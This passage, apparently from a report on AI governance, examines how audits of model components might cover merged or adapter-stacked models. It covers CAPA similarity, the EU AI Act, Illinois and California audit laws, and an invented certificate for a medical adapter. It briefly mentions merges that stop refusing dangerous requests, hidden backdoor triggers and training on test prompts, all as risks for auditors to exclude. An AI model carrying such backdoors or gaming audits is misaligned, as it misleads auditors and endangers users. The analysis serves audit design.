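where c_obs is how often the two models agree and c_exp is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. Identical, fully confident models score 1 and independent ones score 0. An earlier example had an expert and a merged model that each answered 80 of 100 questions correctly, with only 60 correct answers in common. If each question has four options and both models are fully confident in their choices, the observed agreement is 0.6 and the expected agreement is

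$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2\times\tfrac13\approx0.653$$

CAPA is then about −0.15, so the models agree slightly less than two unrelated models would. Their capability profiles could still be identical if both get the same share right at every difficulty level.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because general-purpose models are defined by their broad abilities. This is a serious limitation for safety audits, because a merge that kept every ability but stopped refusing dangerous requests would be at a distance of zero from the original. The researchers recognise that a model's tendencies, and so its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, and suggest adding a profile of tendencies in future work.

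They also consider indicators that are easier to measure, such as the cost, compute and data used for a modification. They list fine-tuning, distillation, unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), pruning and quantisation (storing the weights with less precision) as modifications. The list doesn't include merging, though they say it is incomplete. Quantisation is probably the closest to merging because it also needs little compute and no training data, which leaves only the strength of the change to measure. For a merge, that would mean measuring the coefficients, the norm of the change or the number of weights affected.

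Only experiments can show whether any of these indicators predicts a change in behaviour, and the earlier evidence on distance is discouraging. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a method in which researchers vary the indicators systematically on several models, measure how far each capability profile moves, and set a limit only if the indicators predict the movement well. Researchers could use the same method for merges.

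### Changes planned in advance

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which are complete products for sensitive uses. These systems need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the main requirements or alters the intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that moving a system into a high-risk use can also trigger new duties, so a merge that adds medical skills to a general assistant could create such duties even if its developer never becomes a model provider.

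The words "foreseen or planned" could help a company that stacks adapters. If its initial assessment lists six stacks and includes test results for each, the company has a good argument that switching between them later is not a substantial modification. Listing the stacks without testing them would make the argument much weaker, because the company would have planned the change without showing that the result complies. The Act explicitly allows planned changes to systems that continue to learn after release, but adapters and merging don't appear in the provisions that Pacchiardi and colleagues quote.

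To cover untested stacks, an assessment would need an upper bound on how much stacking could change the model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered such bounds for fine-tuning. They know of no technique that provides them and doubt that one will appear soon.

### US state laws on AI audits

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires audits of large AI developers. The act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. A frontier developer is a person who trains such a model, or initiates its training, using that much computing power.

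From 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties, which include writing and following a safety framework and publishing reports on its models. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls. The law doesn't require the auditor to judge any particular set of weights.

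A third party who averages two published frontier models would probably escape these duties, because averaging uses almost no computing power and is not training in the usual sense. The merged model might still qualify as a frontier model, since its parents were trained with enough compute. The definitions don't mention merging, and it is unclear how they apply to two parents trained separately with 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations each. The sum exceeds the threshold, but the law refers to "the original training run" in the singular.

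The law may still apply to such merges indirectly. It defines deployment as making a model available for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and it requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their models. A large developer that publishes its weights could therefore have to consider what people might foreseeably merge them with. The developer must also publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of its own model, but it sets out in its own safety framework how it decides what counts as substantial.

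California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme in which a state agency will designate independent verification organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems for an AI model that are needed to comply with state law. A merged model is an AI model in the ordinary sense, so its developer could ask for an audit. But if no state law imposes duties on that developer, the auditor would have few required controls to assess.

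SB 813 also encourages the agency to accept existing audit reports prepared for substantially similar requirements. Because the similarity must be between requirements rather than models, this does not give permission to reuse a component audit for a merged model. A reused report must still satisfy California's own rules. In a lawsuit over harm from developing, modifying or using an AI model, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. The law doesn't specify whether a component audit would count in a case about a merge.

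A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state will open a public register by 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell or carry out covered AI audits. They must be independent and give each client a signed report. The legislature's summary contains no rule about which versions of a model a report covers or when the report stops applying.

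### A conditional certificate

These laws don't define what a component audit can guarantee about a merged model, so auditors have to define it themselves. The certificate below, for a medical adapter called MED-1, gives a firm finding about the adapter on its base model and sets conditions under which particular stacks can receive their own finding. All names and results are invented, and real hashes would be much longer.

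| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| Artifact | The auditor tested adapter MED-1 (hash 7c1e) on base model BASE-7 (hash 09ab), at strength 1 and 16-bit precision, with the system instruction in Annex A. |
| Finding | The model gave no harmful answers to 3,000 independent prompts from source P, as labelled by classifier C. With 95% confidence, its harmful compliance rate on prompts from P is below 0.1% by that measure. |
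| Exclusions | The auditor makes no claim about other sources of prompts, attackers who adapt their prompts, hidden triggers, or what the model could do after further training. |
| Permitted stacks | Users may add SAFE-2 (hash 51d0), GER-3 (hash e882) or both. MED-1 must have strength 0.5 or 1, and each partner must have strength 1. Users must multiply each adapter's factors before adding the results. All other settings must match Annex A. |
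| Tests after stacking | The auditor runs the exact stack on 3,000 new prompts from P, and on the 50 prompts in Annex B on which MED-1 came closest to failing. The stack passes if it gives no harmful answers and keeps at least 95% of MED-1's score on the medical test in Annex C. |
| Effect of a pass | The auditor makes no safety claim about a stack before it passes. After a pass, the auditor reports a harmful compliance rate below 0.16% on prompts from P, by the same measure. The 95% confidence level covers all six permitted stacks together. |
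| Events that void it | Any change to a listed file, strength, precision or system instruction; any further adapter, merge or fine-tuning; a backdoor in a listed part; evidence that a developer trained on the test prompts; a serious fault in classifier C; or the passing of 12 months. |

The list allows six stacks because there are three choices of partners and two strengths for MED-1. Testing them all takes 18,000 runs on the new prompts, and the union bound gives the limit of 0.16%. The auditor could run these tests before issuing the certificate, as with the approved lists discussed earlier. Users would then only have to check that their files and settings match.

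The certificate lists individual strengths instead of a range because nobody has a reliable limit on how the model behaves between two tested settings. For an averaged model, the same clause would give the merging method and exact coefficients. The medical test excludes stacks that avoid harmful answers only because they produce nonsense.

Hash checks can be stricter than necessary. Pacchiardi and colleagues list a change of storage format as an alteration that can't affect behaviour, but converting a file usually changes its hash. The auditor could avoid this by hashing the weights in a fixed order and precision instead of the file.

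### One permitted stack and one excluded stack

Suppose a hospital wants to combine BASE-7 with MED-1 at strength 0.5 and SAFE-2 at strength 1. The hashes match, the partner is on the list and the strengths are allowed, so the stack is eligible for testing. If it passes, the hospital can cite the 0.16% limit for this stack. A single harmful answer would fail the stack, even though every part had a clean audit and the auditor had approved the combination for testing. If someone later found a backdoor in SAFE-2, the hospital would lose its certificate, as would users of the three other permitted stacks that contain SAFE-2.

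The hospital then adds CODE-9, a public coding adapter that has passed its own audit on BASE-7. Despite that audit, the new stack is excluded because CODE-9 is not a permitted partner. The stack may be safe, and the hospital can pay for a direct test of it, but it can't cite the certificate for MED-1 or the result for the previous stack.

The auditor could instead add CODE-9 to the list at strength 1. This would raise the number of permitted stacks from 6 to 14, and testing the 8 new stacks on fresh prompts would take another 24,000 runs. If every run passed, keeping 95% confidence across the whole list would raise the limit for every stack from 0.16% to 0.19%.
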